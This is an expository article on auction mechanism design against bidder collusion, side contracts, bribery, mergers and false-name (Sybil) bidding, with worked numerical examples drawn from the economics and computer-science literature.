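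Colluders can always raise the price but don't want to, so Goldberg and Hartline bounded the risk by considering every lower price that colluders might bring about. A lower price wins only if it attracts proportionally more buyers. Each step down the ladder therefore requires about three times as many buyers, which makes the colluders about a third as likely to change the rounded count. These chances add up to a total of order t/m, where m is roughly the number of people who bid at least the highest of these prices. With the grid and ladder above, their formula puts the chance that five colluders can gain at no more than 4.4% when m is 1,000 and 0.43% when m is 10,000.

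The bound is useless if m is not much larger than t, as may happen when a few rich buyers account for most of the possible profit. The seller can then consider only prices whose rounded count is at least some minimum ℓ, which reduces the risk to order t/ℓ for any set of bids. But this can greatly reduce profit. If 200 buyers value a copy at 1, one values it at 10,000, and ℓ is 100, the seller earns about 200 instead of 10,000.

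Everyone who buys in this auction pays the same price, so the guarantee also covers colluders who can pass copies to one another.

### Selling a limited number of units

With only k units for sale, the seller must also avoid promising more than k. Goldberg and Hartline's second auction works as follows.

1. The seller puts each bidder in a sample with probability 1/k and takes the highest bid in the sample as the price p. On average the sample contains one of the top k bidders, so p is a rough estimate of the kth highest value.
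2. The seller counts the bids at or above p and rounds the count up to the random grid. Call the result n.
3. If n is at most k, the seller offers everyone a unit at p. Otherwise each bidder independently gets the offer with probability k/(2n) and gets no offer the rest of the time.
4. If more than k people accept, the seller cancels the offers and runs the ordinary (k+1)th-price auction.

Suppose there are 100 units, 150 people bid at least p, and the count rounds up to 157.6. Each bidder gets an offer with probability 0.32, so the seller sells about 48 units on average. This leaves about half the units unsold, but it keeps the chance that more than 100 people accept below one in 100,000.

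A coalition can gain only if one of its members is in the sample, if it can change the rounded count, or if too many people accept. The first has a probability of at most t/k, which is 5% for five colluders and 100 units. The second is also of order t/k, and the third is much smaller. So the auction is t-truthful except with a probability of order t/k. With a single item, as in the example of A, B and C, the sample includes every bidder, so the technique guarantees nothing.

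Goldberg and Hartline proved that the expected efficiency is at least 1/32 of the best possible. The highest bid in the sample ranks between k/2 and k about a quarter of the time. The rounded count is then below 2k, so each of the top k/2 bidders gets an offer with probability at least a quarter. Those bidders account for at least half of the greatest possible value, and multiplying the three fractions gives 1/32. The proof has a small error, since the first fraction is slightly under a quarter (about 0.239 when k is large), but the bound still holds because the average chance of an offer is at least 0.36.

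The guarantee of one thirty-second is a low worst-case bound, and an ordinary auction with a few colluders often does far better. The profit auction loses much less. Goldberg and Hartline remarked that this reverses the usual pattern, in which profit is the harder of the two to guarantee.

### Asking bidders who their partners are

The posted-price theorem also assumes that bidders report only their values. Green and Laffont noted that a planner who knew the coalitions could treat each one as a single participant. A seller could try to learn the coalitions by asking the bidders.

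Kudva and Aswani (2025), in *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information*, give an example of how collusion can lower the price. Five bidders value a unit at 103, 102, 101, 70 and 1, and there are three units. If everyone bids honestly, the top three win and pay 70 each. If the bidders with values of 103 and 101 collude by having the latter bid 0, the price falls to 1 and the bidder with a value of 70 gets the third unit.

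Suppose the two colluders declare themselves and the seller applies the VCG rule to them as one bidder who wants two units. The pair wins both units and pays for the loss it causes the others. Without the pair, the bidders at 70 and 1 would have won units, so the pair pays 70 + 1 = 71.

| | Pair's joint gain | Revenue | Total value of the units to the winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone honest, no coalition | 64 | 210 | 306 |
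| Secret coalition | 102 | 3 | 275 |
| Declared coalition | 133 | 141 | 306 |

The pair does better by declaring itself than by underbidding in secret, and the units go to the people who value them most. A coalition has no reason to leave a member off its list, because the seller would then count that member as a rival and charge the coalition more.

A bidder does have a reason to add names. In the single-item auction, if A could simply claim B as a partner, B's bid of 7 would no longer count against A, and A would pay 4. Requiring B to confirm the claim doesn't fully solve the problem. If B named A, A would do best to name B too, so truthful reporting would not always be A's best strategy.

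Chen and Micali (2012), in *Collusive dominant-strategy truthfulness*, found a mechanism for selling identical units in which every coalition's dominant strategy is to have its members truthfully report their values and which coalition they belong to. The mechanism guarantees efficiency even when members can pay one another and coordinate perfectly, and a truthful coalition never takes a loss. They also showed that the Vickrey auction can lose a great deal of efficiency when colluders act on wrong beliefs about other bidders.

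Their mechanism requires the seller to know the highest value anyone could have for a unit and to be able to impose large fines. Deckelbaum and Micali (2017), in *Collusion, efficiency, and dominant strategies*, removed both requirements for auctions of identical units. They also proved that no comparable mechanism exists for package auctions in which bidders can have any values, even with extra assumptions.

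Designers of package auctions therefore have to accept a weaker guarantee. Chen, Micali and Valiant's *Robustly Leveraging Collusion in Combinatorial Auctions* starts from the fact that two colluders can reduce both the revenue and the efficiency of VCG to zero in such auctions. In their mechanism, each participant names a coalition, lists the goods it wants, and proposes a sale of all the goods to particular people at stated prices. If a participant names someone who does not name them back, the participant pays one fine to the seller and another to the person they named, and the seller cancels the sale.

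Otherwise, the proposal with the highest total price wins. A coin flip then usually decides whether the winner's coalition gets its listed goods for free or the seller carries out the winning proposal. In the second case, the winner keeps what the buyers pay but must cover the price of anything a buyer refuses. The winner owes the highest total proposed by anyone outside their declared coalition so, as in the VCG example, their declared partners' proposals do not raise their bill.

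The mechanism guarantees that revenue and efficiency add up to about a sixth of the value of the best allocation that any one coalition could work out from what its members know about everyone's values. This guarantee holds as long as participants avoid strategies that are bound to do worse than another and expect others to do the same. It doesn't require dominant strategies.

All these mechanisms assume that each participant belongs to exactly one coalition, possibly as its only member, and that each coalition maximises its members' total utility. Coalitions may be secret, and in Chen, Micali and Valiant's model they may form after the seller announces the rules, but they must be settled before anyone reports. Bribes can create deals that overlap. If A pays B to bid low and B has a separate deal with C, but A and C have no deal with each other, B has no correct list to submit. Chen, Micali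 and Valiant's consistency check would accept such reports, but their proof does not cover participants with overlapping deals.

The mechanism also faces two practical objections. First, bidders would have to admit to colluding, which is illegal in many countries, and Chen and colleagues accept that their mechanism in effect makes collusion legal. Second, the seller rewards bidders for forming coalitions. In the example with three units, the pair gains 64 as two independent bidders and 133 as a declared coalition. If all five bidders declared a single coalition, they would pay nothing.

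### Knowing who is honest

The theorem also assumes that any two bidders might be colluding. Kudva and Aswani assume instead that the seller can sort bidders into honest ones and colluders by some outside method, such as a statistical test on past bids. They point out that such tests usually cannot prove guilt in court, where prosecutors need evidence of communication, but a seller could still use them as a precaution.

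Although the honest bidders have no secret partners, computing a price from all their bids and offering it to everyone is not strategyproof, because each honest bidder would help set their own price. In the five-bidder example, the honest bids are 102, 70 and 1. If the seller charged the average of these bids, the price would be about 58. The bidder with a value of 102 could bid 60, lower the price to about 44, and still win.

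Kudva and Aswani's hybrid auction avoids this by setting aside k units for the honest bidders, which the seller sells by the usual rule, at the (k+1)th highest honest bid. The seller then offers the remaining units to the colluders at the same price, and draws lots if too many accept. Neither a winning honest bidder nor a colluder can change the price through what they report. If everyone competed for the same units, colluders would accept offers they did not want, as they do when a seller draws lots at a posted price.

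The result depends heavily on k, as the same five bidders show.

| Units set aside for honest bidders | Price | Units sold | Revenue | Total value of the units to their final owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 102 | 1 | 102 | 103 |
| 1 | 70 | 3 | 210 | 306 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 275 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 173 |

With one unit set aside, the seller does as well as if everyone had been honest, while with two the outcome is the same as under secret collusion. The seller has to choose k before seeing the bids, since otherwise bidders could influence the choice. Kudva and Aswani choose k to maximise expected efficiency (or a lower bound on it), which takes some knowledge of how values are distributed. A bad guess about the distribution reduces revenue and efficiency but gives nobody a reason to lie.

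They prove that, with the best k, the hybrid's expected efficiency is at least that of a VCG auction held among the honest bidders alone. This is a weak guarantee, because they also prove that an ordinary VCG auction with the colluders present meets it. When each bidder wants one unit, colluders in a VCG auction never gain by overbidding to win more units. Each of them bids either their true value or 0, so at worst the effect is the same as if they had stayed out of the auction. Their collusion never hurts an honest bidder, and the seller bears the whole loss.

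The argument for the hybrid therefore rests more on simulations. Kudva and Aswani simulated sales of 10 units with 10 or 100 colluders and 1 to 50 honest bidders, drawing values from four distributions and repeating each case 1,000 times. On average, the hybrid had higher revenue and efficiency than VCG among the honest bidders alone, and it came close to a fully honest VCG auction as the number of honest bidders grew. When there were enough colluders to buy all the units set aside for them, the hybrid also beat ordinary VCG with collusion. With few colluders, some of the units set aside for them can go unsold.

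Kudva and Aswani leave mistakes in the seller's list of colluders to future work, but either kind of mistake can make the auction vulnerable to collusion. Suppose one unit is set aside, and the seller wrongly believes that the bidder with a value of 70 is honest, when that bidder is working with the bidder at 103. The bidder at 70 can lower the price from 70 to 1 by bidding 0. If the seller instead lists an honest bidder as a colluder, the real colluders again have a reason to accept offers they do not want, because doing so improves their odds in the draw against that bidder. The same happens if the colluders belong to two rival rings, because the proof treats them all as one group.

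## Coalitions whose members do not know one another's values

The posted-price theorem rules out every auction in which a coalition could gain, even if its members would not discover the gain. In the proof, bidder A bribes bidder B, who would give up the item for almost nothing. But A does not know B's value, so B has an incentive to ask for a large bribe even if he would accept a tiny one. Economists have therefore also studied coalitions whose members know only their own values and need an incentive to reveal them. Against such a coalition, a seller can often earn far more than with posted prices, and sometimes as much as if nobody colluded.

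### The side contract

*Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 1998) models a government that chooses the size of a public project and taxes its two users. The same model also applies to auctions.

1. Each bidder learns their own value.
2. The seller announces the rules, and each bidder decides whether to take part.
3. A third party, who does not know the values, offers the bidders a side contract. It states what they will bid and pay one another, depending on the values they report to the third party.
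4. If anyone refuses, all bid independently. If everyone accepts, they report their values and the third party enforces the contract.

The third party tries to maximize the members' total utility under three constraints. Members must find it best to report their values truthfully, each must expect at least as much utility as from bidding independently, and the side payments must sum to zero. The third party stands in for the repeated dealings that hold a real coalition together. Because the third party can enforce any contract, the model gives an upper bound on what a coalition can achieve.

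An auction is weakly collusion-proof if the third party can do no better than offer a contract that changes nothing. "Weakly" refers to the assumption that when a person refuses the contract, the other members learn nothing about that person's value. Laffont and Martimort proved that the designer loses nothing by considering only weakly collusion-proof mechanisms, because the designer can write the outcome of any collusion into the rules.

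Laffont and Martimort found in 1997 that a government planning a public project can prevent collusion between its two users at no cost if their values are independent. Preventing collusion is costly if the values are correlated. When users act alone, the government can exploit even a slight correlation by checking each report against the other, and can tax away the users' entire gain. Users who coordinate their reports defeat this check, so the government has to distort the size of the project to discourage them. When the correlation is almost perfect, the government can again come close to the ideal outcome by building nothing if the reports differ, which breaks up the coalition and rarely affects honest users.

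### Selling the problem to the coalition

Laffont and Martimort assumed two people with two possible values each. Che and Kim (2006), in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, found a method that does not need these restrictions. In their first example, a buyer hires one of two suppliers, whose costs are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In a second-price auction the lower bidder gets the job and receives the higher bid, which averages 2/3 if both bid their costs. If the suppliers collude, one of them bids 1 and the buyer pays 1.

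The buyer can instead pay a fixed 2/3 to the higher bidder, who must then pay the lower bidder the amount of the lower bid to do the job. In equilibrium, a supplier with cost c bids 1/2 + c/3. If the costs are 0.3 and 0.6, the bids are 0.6 and 0.7. The first supplier does the job for 0.6 and gains 0.3, and the second keeps the remaining 0.07. Together, the suppliers always receive 2/3 and bear the cost of the job, so their joint gain is highest when the lower-cost supplier does it. The auction already ensures this, so they have nothing to gain by colluding.

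Sellers who use a reserve price face a harder problem, because they sometimes keep an item that the bidders would like to have. Suppose two bidders have values spread uniformly between 0 and 12. The best auction without collusion has a reserve price of 6 and earns 5 on average. Let m(v) be the average payment in that auction of a bidder with value v. Che and Kim's method keeps the same rule for who wins but charges bidder 1

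$$2.5 + m(v_1) - m(v_2),$$

and charges bidder 2 the same with the roles exchanged. The two payments always add up to 5. Since m averages 2.5, each bidder still expects to pay m(v), and so has the same reason to be truthful as before. With values of 10 and 7, the bidders pay 4.625 and 0.375.

A coalition that owes 5 in any case would like to give the item to one of its two members even when both values are below 6. It cannot, because the payment rule for single-parameter bidders also applies inside the coalition. A member with a high value can claim a lower one, so the coalition must leave that member enough utility to make telling the truth more attractive.

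| Coalition takes the item when the higher value is above | Average value created | Left after paying the seller 5 | Needed to keep members truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 4.63 | −0.38 | 0.63 |

The coalition's budget balances only at the seller's choice of 6. The seller chose 6 because it maximises the value created minus what truthful members must keep, so every other plan leaves the coalition short of money.

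Che and Kim proved that with independent values and risk-neutral bidders, a seller facing a coalition can secure any revenue that is possible without one. This holds regardless of who organises the coalition, whose interests it favours, or whether members can pass goods to one another. With correlated values, their method fails for two bidders, in line with Laffont and Martimort's result, but it usually works for three or more, because adding bidders increases the number of payments the seller can adjust faster than the number of conditions those payments must meet. With two bidders who have two possible values each, there are 8 payments and 12 conditions. Adding a third bidder with three possible values raises these to 36 payments and 29 conditions.

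The method also covers coalitions of only some bidders, if values are independent and the seller can identify two members. Those two then absorb all the variation in what the other bidders pay. The other bidders must be willing to take part and tell the truth whatever anyone else reports, since the coalition might otherwise profit at their expense.

### Buyers who resell, and groups choosing efficiently

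Private information also hinders buyers who trade among themselves. *Optimal Second-degree Price Discrimination under Arbitrage* (Jeon and Menicucci, 2005) studies a monopolist who sells packages of different sizes to buyers with high or low demand. Suppose the two kinds of buyer are equally likely, a unit costs 1 to make, and q units are worth 8√q to a high-demand buyer and 6√q to a low-demand one. Without collusion, the seller's best menu is 16 units for 28 or 4 units for 12. High-demand buyers gain 4 from either package and choose the larger one.

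If two high-demand buyers meet, one can take the small package. They then pay 40 for 20 units and split them equally, which raises their joint gain from 8 to 10.60 and cuts the seller's profit from 24 to 20. The seller can prevent this by making each buyer's payment depend on the other's choice. Two large packages then cost 26 each and two small ones 14 each. If the choices differ, the large package costs 30 and the small one 10. High-demand buyers still pay 28 on average and low-demand buyers 12, but two high-demand buyers now gain 12 together by each choosing the large package. The seller's profit is always 20, which was its average before.

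A low-demand buyer values an extra unit more than a high-demand buyer does, so a trade still looks attractive when one of each meets. Moving one unit would create a gain of 0.40 whenever such a pair forms, which is half the time, for an average of 0.20. But the extra unit also gives high-demand buyers more reason to claim low demand. Keeping them honest would cost the coalition about 0.24 on average, so the trade never happens. Jeon and Menicucci assume that the seller serves nobody unless both buyers sign up before they form a coalition.

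Safronov's *Coalition-proof full efficient implementation* applies a related idea to a planner who wants the efficient outcome instead of revenue, such as a mayor deciding which district gets a new nursery. Each pair of people compensate each other for the effects of their reports, instead of each person making a single VCG payment for their total effect on everyone else. A truthful person then gets the payoff they could expect from the efficient outcome, whatever the others report, so a group that lies cannot take anything from truthful outsiders. The group gets the rest of the total payoff, which is largest when the outcome is efficient, so it cannot gain by lying. The mechanism works only under certain conditions. It doesn't contradict Green and Laffont's theorem that efficient mechanisms fail against coalitions, because that theorem covers only mechanisms in which truth-telling is a dominant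 strategy.

### Agreeing before signing up

In Che and Kim's auction, the bidders commit to paying the seller before they can form a coalition. Che and Kim acknowledged that the method fails if bidders can agree earlier. *Auction design in the presence of collusion* (Pavlov 2008) illustrates this with the two-bidder auction above, on a scale from 0 to 12. If the bidders compare values first, they can refuse to take part whenever both values are below 5. That happens about 17% of the time, and the seller's average revenue falls from 5 to 4.13.

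Pavlov's alternative charges the bidders only when the item sells. Each bidder either bids or stays out. A sole bidder gets the item for 6.67, whatever the bid. If both bid, the higher bidder gets the item and pays their own bid to the loser, who pays 6.67 to the seller. In equilibrium, a bidder with a value v above 6 bids v/3 + 4.33. With values of 10 and 7, the bids are 7.67 and 6.67, so the winner gains 2.33 and the loser gains 1. The item sells three times out of four, and the seller again earns 5 on average.

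Since the pair always pays 6.67 for the item, it would do better to buy only when one of them values it above 6.67. This would raise their average joint utility from 2.00 to about 2.02. But the item would sell less often, which would reduce what the coalition must pay high-value members to report their values honestly. Everyone with a value above 6.67 would lose about 0.18, and everyone below 6 would gain the same amount. High-value bidders would therefore refuse the contract, which a single refusal can block.

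Pavlov worked out exactly when this approach fully protects the seller. Suppose the n bidders' values are independent draws from a distribution F with density f. Let v* be the best reserve price without collusion and R the revenue it earns. The seller can still earn R if and only if

$$v^* + \frac{F(v^*)}{f(v^*)} \;\ge\; \frac{R}{1-F(v^*)^n}.$$

The right side is the price the seller must charge for each sale. The left side is the most that a coalition run for the benefit of its highest-value members would pay when the highest value among its members is v*. In the example, the two sides are 12 and 6.67. When values are spread uniformly from 0 upwards, the condition holds for any number of bidders. A seller facing a ring of all three bidders with values between 0 and 12 can therefore earn 6.38, compared with 5.67 from a second-price auction with the best reserve price and at most 3 from a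 2-truthful auction.

Che and Kim (2009), in *Optimal collusion-proof auctions*, independently reached similar conclusions. The seller loses nothing to collusion if at least one bidder stays out of the coalition, if there are several rival rings, or if the best auction without collusion leaves the item unsold often enough, as defined by Pavlov's condition. For example, if two bidders' values are spread uniformly over a range of length 1, the seller sometimes keeps the item in the best auction without collusion whenever the range starts below 1, but avoids all losses from collusion only if it starts at about 0.63 or less.

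Collusion reduces the seller's revenue if the seller would otherwise always sell. With two bidders and values between 10 and 11, the seller earns 10.33 on average from honest bidding and 10.02 from a reserve price against a perfectly run ring. Pavlov's best auction with a single price earns 10.10, so the seller recovers only about a quarter of the loss when the colluders do not know one another's values. Charging the two bidders different prices and selling them a lottery adds less than 0.01, and only if the seller can prevent resale.

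### Who can refuse, and who can bear a loss

The protection depends on bidders deciding whether to collude after they learn their values. Wu (2025), in *Posted Price and a Knockout Auction*, considered bidders who meet in many auctions and collude if it benefits them on average. The plan that high-value bidders refused in Pavlov's auction would then go ahead, because it raises every bidder's average utility, and the seller's revenue would fall from 5 to 4.61. Wu proved that the auction with the best guaranteed revenue sets a single price for the coalition, and the seller runs the knockout that decides who buys at that price. With two bidders and values between 0 and 12, the price is 6.93 and the seller earns 4.62. With three bidders, the price and revenue equal those of the best reserve price against a ring of all three.

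Another assumption is that bidders draw no conclusions about a person who refuses a side contract. If they do, the auction may have other equilibria that are worse for the seller. Pavlov removes these equilibria by adding an option to buy the item at once at a carefully chosen price, but concedes that such devices may have little practical use.

Bidders must also be willing to risk a loss. In Che and Kim's auction, the bidder with a value of 7 pays 0.375 and gets nothing, and in Pavlov's, a sole bidder who values the item at 6.20 pays 6.67 for it. These bidders break even or gain on average, but those who are short of cash or averse to risk would want compensation. Aggarwal, Bhawalkar and colleagues make this objection in *Maximizing revenue in the presence of intermediaries* (2021) and add that these auctions depend on the details of bidders' payoffs. They propose a posted price instead,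 which needs much less information and never makes a buyer pay more than their value.

### Coalitions without side payments

In these auctions, the coalition fails because it can't afford to keep its members honest or because some of them refuse to cooperate. Refusal is an even greater obstacle in a weak cartel, whose members cannot pay one another. In *Weak Cartels and Collusion-Proof Auctions*, Che, Condorelli and Kim (2018) studied when bidders can coordinate so that some gain and nobody loses, whatever their values. They found that the efficient and revenue-maximising auctions both resist this only if every bidder's distribution of values is concave, meaning that higher values are never more common than lower ones.

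Suppose two bidders with values between 0 and 12 agree to bid zero and let the seller draw lots. A bidder with a value of 12 expects to gain 6 from the lottery. Under honest bidding, that bidder always wins and pays the rival's value. If high values are common and the rival's value averages 8, the expected gain from honest bidding is only 4, so even the strongest bidder prefers the lottery. If low values are common and the average is 4, the expected gain from honest bidding is 8, so the strongest bidder refuses the agreement. With uniform values, a bidder at 12 is indifferent and everyone below gains from the agreement. Condorelli, in *Weak Cartels at Standard Auctions*, found that, with identical bidders, no agreement can improve on honest bidding if and only if the density of values is strictly decreasing.

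Che and colleagues found that when all bidders' values come from the same single-peaked distribution, the revenue-maximising collusion-proof method is an ordinary auction with a minimum bid. If nobody bids that much, the seller negotiates with the bidders one at a time. This fits the lottery example, since bidders still compete in the range above the peak, where higher values are rarer.

### A single bribe

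A coalition can form without a third party or a detailed contract. *Bribing and Signalling in Second Price Auctions* (Eső and Schummer, 2002) models two bidders who each know only their own value. Before a second-price auction, one of them can offer the other money to bid 0. The deal is easy to enforce because the briber can often see whether the other bidder takes part in the auction.

Suppose the bribe is fixed at 4 and values are spread uniformly between 0 and 12. In the equilibrium with bribery, a bidder offers the bribe if their value is above 5.07, and the other accepts whatever their own value is. Even a rival with a value of 12 accepts, because they infer from the offer that the briber's value is between 5.07 and 12, or 8.54 on average. They therefore expect to gain only 3.46 by competing. Without that information, they would expect to gain 6 and would refuse the bribe, so what the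 offer reveals helps the bribe succeed. If the fixed bribe is less than about 3.7, rivals with the highest values turn it down.

The seller's average revenue in this example falls from 4 to 0.92, and the bidder with the lower value gets the item one time in six. Graham and Marshall's ring never causes this kind of loss when bidders' values come from the same distribution.

In another equilibrium, nobody offers a bribe. It requires the rival to believe that an offer would come from someone with a very low value, who would be easy to beat. But a bidder who values the item at less than 4 would lose money by paying 4 for it. Eső and Schummer show that the equilibrium fails standard tests of whether such beliefs are reasonable.

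If the briber can choose the amount, the offer reveals more. In the equilibrium they consider most plausible, bribers with values below a threshold offer a different amount for each value, so the bribe reveals their exact value. Bribers with values above the threshold all offer the same amount, which the rival always accepts. The item still sometimes goes to the bidder who values it less.

Che and Kim tested their method against a deal that one of two bidders, who knows their own value, proposes to the other. With independent values, the seller still earns as much as without collusion, provided that refusing the deal does not change what the bidders believe about each other. A seller can resist such a bribe by changing how the bidders pay, but only if the bidders commit to taking part in the auction before the briber makes an offer.

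## Merging and splitting bidders in package auctions

Colluding bidders can merge into one bidder, and a single bidder can imitate a coalition by registering under several names. In a single-item second-price auction, a merger can only lower the price and extra names can only raise it. In a package auction, which lets bidders bid on combinations of items, a merger can also raise prices and extra names can lower them, depending on what the rivals want.

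### Three mergers under VCG

In each of these cases, bidders 1 and 2 win in a VCG auction, which charges each winner the loss they cause the others.

Suppose two identical units are for sale. Bidders 1 and 2 each want one unit and value it at 10, and a rival wants one unit and values it at 6. If bidder 1 were absent, the rival would get a unit, so bidder 1 pays 6, and so does bidder 2. If bidders 1 and 2 merge, the merged firm's absence would free both units, but the rival wants only one, so the firm pays 6 instead of 12.

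Bidder 1 values item X at 6, and bidder 2 values item Y at 6. A rival values the pair at 10 and either item alone at nothing. If bidder 1 were absent, the rival would win the pair and gain 10, while bidder 2 would lose 6. Bidder 1 therefore pays the difference, 4, and by symmetry so does bidder 2. If the two bidders merged, they would pay 10 instead of 8 in total.

Bidders 1 and 2 have the same values as before, but the rival values each item at 5 whether or not it gets the other. They pay 5 each if they bid separately and 10 in total if they merge, so the merger changes nothing.

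*Optimal Shill Bidding in the VCG Mechanism* (Sher 2008) splits the effect of a merger into two parts. The first part is the change when the members stop competing with one another. Losing members withdraw, and each winner bids only on the package they are going to win, and bids enough to still win it if a partner dropped out. This never raises the coalition's total payment. For example, if bidders 1 and 2 both bid 10 and the rival can't beat either of them alone, neither causes any loss and both pay nothing. The second part is the change in price when these members then become one bidder.

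| Rival's values | Separate and truthful | Separate, without competing | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit at 6 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| The pair at 10 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Each item at 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The second part depends only on the rivals' values. Let w(S) be the most that the rivals could get in total from a set of items S, let R be the items they win, and let bidders 1 and 2 win packages X and Y. Without competing, the two pay

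$$[w(R \cup X) - w(R)] + [w(R \cup Y) - w(R)],$$

and after merging they pay

$$w(R \cup X \cup Y) - w(R).$$

The merged price is lower if the items are substitutes for the rivals, meaning that having one makes the other worth less to them, and higher if the items are complements, meaning that having one makes the other worth more. Sher proved that nobody gains by splitting and no group that has stopped competing gains by merging if and only if the rivals' values are additive, meaning that each item is worth the same to them whatever else they have.

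The condition that the group has already stopped competing matters. When A (value 10) and B (value 7) merge to buy a single item against C (value 4), they save 3 because they no longer compete with each other, even though values for a single item are always additive.

Splitting reverses merging, because a firm with the combined values of bidders 1 and 2 that registers under two names gets the same result as the two bidders would by submitting the same bids. Against the rival who wants the pair, the firm saves 2 if it bids 6 under each name and saves 10 if it bids 10 under each.

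Sher found that when bidders outside a coalition see the items as substitutes, the coalition's best plan keeps the outcome efficient and does not hurt those bidders, so the seller bears the whole cost. Otherwise, the best plan may give items to bidders who value them less.

VCG can also discourage useful mergers. Suppose a merged firm could get extra value s from using X and Y together. Against the rival who wants the pair, it would gain 12 + s − 10 = 2 + s, while the separate bidders together gain 12 − 8 = 4, so the merger is profitable only if s is more than 2. In Ausubel and Milgrom's example with two spectrum licences, the firms want to merge only if the merger creates more than $2 billion of extra value.

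### Losing bidders who win for free

Bidders who ought to lose can also get the price of 0 shown in the table. In another of Ausubel and Milgrom's examples, bidder 1 values two licences together at $2 billion and one alone at nothing, while bidders 2 and 3 each value a single licence at $0.5 billion. If everyone bids truthfully, bidder 1 wins both licences and pays $1 billion.

If bidders 2 and 3 each bid $2 billion, they win. Without bidder 2, the highest total bid would still be the $2 billion that bidder 3 offers, so bidder 2 imposes no loss on the others and pays nothing. The same is true of bidder 3. Each gains $0.5 billion without any side payment, so VCG fails even the weak version of group strategyproofness. The seller loses $1 billion, and the licences go to bidders whose combined value for them is half of bidder 1's.

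Each bidder depends on the other to carry out the plan. If bidder 2 bids $2 billion and bidder 3 bids truthfully, both still win, but bidder 2 pays $1.5 billion for a licence worth $0.5 billion. Bidder 3 pays nothing whether they keep the agreement or break it, so they have no reason of their own to do either.

Ausubel and Milgrom proved that losing bidders can never gain by such plans if the items are substitutes for every bidder. Then a loser who wins a package as part of a group pays at least as much as they would have to pay to win it alone, which is at least what the package is worth to them. For example, if bidder 1 valued each licence at $1 billion, bidders 2 and 3 would each have to pay $1 billion. Conversely, if bidders can have any additive values, and some bidder might not treat the items as substitutes, there are always cases in which losers can profit together. In some cases,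 adding a bidder also lowers the seller's revenue.

### Bidding under several names

An auction is false-name-proof if no bidder can gain by bidding under several identities. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2004) studied false-name bidding in *The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions* because internet bidders can easily open extra accounts. A bidder can do this alone, without having to find, pay or trust a partner.

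Sher worked out the best way to use false names against known bids. Suppose a bidder values each of two goods at 1.50, and a rival values each at 1 but the pair at 4. A truthful bid loses. If the bidder instead bids 3.50 on each good under a separate name, it wins both and pays 1 for each, for a gain of 1. When the goods are pure complements for the rivals, the best plan uses one name for each item. When some goods are complements and others are substitutes, finding the best plan is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

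Using false names is also risky. If the rival had valued the pair at 6, the two names would still have won but paid 2.50 each, and the bidder would have lost 2. Sher proved that a VCG auction has no dominant strategy when bidders can use false names.

VCG is false-name-proof when the items are substitutes for every bidder. But Yokoo and colleagues proved that no false-name-proof package auction can be efficient for all possible values. Their argument can be illustrated with a rival who values a pair of goods at 12 and either good alone at nothing.

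1. P values the first good at 10 and Q values the second at 10. An efficient auction must let them win. It must also let P win if P's value is only 2.01, because 12.01 is more than 12, and it can then charge P at most 2.01. P could report 2.01 when the true value is 10, so the price must be at most 2.01 then too. The same is true of Q.
2. Now replace P and Q with one bidder who values each good at 10. This bidder could register as P and Q, so the auction must sell both goods to them for at most 4.02.
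3. Finally, suppose the bidder values each good at only 5. The rival should win, because 12 is more than 10. But if the bidder claims to value each good at 10, they get both for at most 4.02 and gain at least 5.98. The auction is therefore not strategyproof.

Making an auction false-name-proof can greatly reduce its efficiency. *False-Name Bidding and Economic Efficiency in Combinatorial Auctions* (Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta, 2014) cites a result by Iwasaki and colleagues that, under one further condition, no false-name-proof auction of m goods can guarantee more than 2/(m+1) of the greatest possible value, or about 18% with ten goods.

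Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta therefore argue that a seller who cares about efficiency may do better to keep VCG and tolerate false names. They measure complementarity by α, the largest factor by which a good's value can rise when a bidder already has others. If bidders never risk a loss and their bids respect the same limit, every equilibrium of a VCG auction with false names achieves at least 1/(1+α) of the greatest possible value. In one of their examples, a bidder values either of two licences at $1 billion alone, but the second adds $7 billion, so α is 7 and the guarantee is one-eighth. A rival who values one licence or both at $4 billion can use two names to win both, which cuts the total value from $8 billion to $4 billion.

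### Why false-name-proofness and group strategyproofness are independent

Yokoo and colleagues showed that an auction can be false-name-proof without being group strategyproof, and vice versa. For example, let bidder 1 value two goods at 10 and 9, bidder 2 value them at 9 and 10, and each value the pair at 18. The goods are substitutes, so VCG is false-name-proof. If both bid truthfully, each wins their favourite good for 8 and gains 2. If each bids only on their favourite, both pay nothing and gain 10. Both are strictly better off, so the auction fails even weak group strategyproofness.

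Conversely, an auction can resist coalitions and still reward a bidder for using several names. Suppose a seller posts a price of 5 for one item and draws lots among those who accept. Without side payments, no coalition can gain by answering falsely, because any member who does so either gives up a chance of a profit or risks buying at a loss. But if A values the item at 10 and only B also accepts, entering under three names instead of one raises A's chance of winning from one-half to three-quarters and A's expected gain from 2.50 to 3.75.

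Organisers sometimes want lotteries anyway. A concert promoter may sell cheap tickets and limit the number per buyer to give poorer fans a chance, but resellers get round the limit with extra accounts, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. In *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms*, Pan, Mazorra and colleagues (2024) proved that for a single item the second-price auction is the only strategyproof auction that always sells, treats bidders symmetrically, charges nothing to bidders with a value of zero and gives nobody a reason to add a fake bidder. Blockchains usually guard against extra accounts by making the chance of building a block proportional to computing work or money staked, but such lotteries are not strategyproof.

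Suppose a bidder has value 10 and its n − 1 rivals all bid 6. If the bidder does not always win, it can add a fake bidder who also bids 6. The fake bidder gets 1/n of the chance that one of the bids of 6 wins, and each unit of that chance is worth at least 4 to the real bidder. To make the fake bidder unprofitable, the auction must lower the real bidder's utility by at least this expected gain whenever another rival bids 6. The bidder's utility cannot exceed 10, but the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, so the chance that a rival wins must come arbitrarily close to zero as the number of rivals grows.

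A bidder with value 10 who faces one rival at 6 could create that situation with fake bidders, so the auction must give the bidder a utility of at least 4 without them. The same argument gives at least 10 − v against a rival at any lower value v. But in any symmetric auction that always sells, the bidder's average utility over rival values between 0 and 10 is exactly 5. The average of 10 − v is also 5, so the bidder must get exactly 10 − v, the second-price utility.

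Pan and colleagues found that this result does not hold when several units are sold and each bidder wants only one. They found that it also fails if using fake bidders only has to be unprofitable on average, assuming everyone else bids truthfully under one name. The seller can then, for example, hold a lottery when there are few bidders and an auction when there are many.

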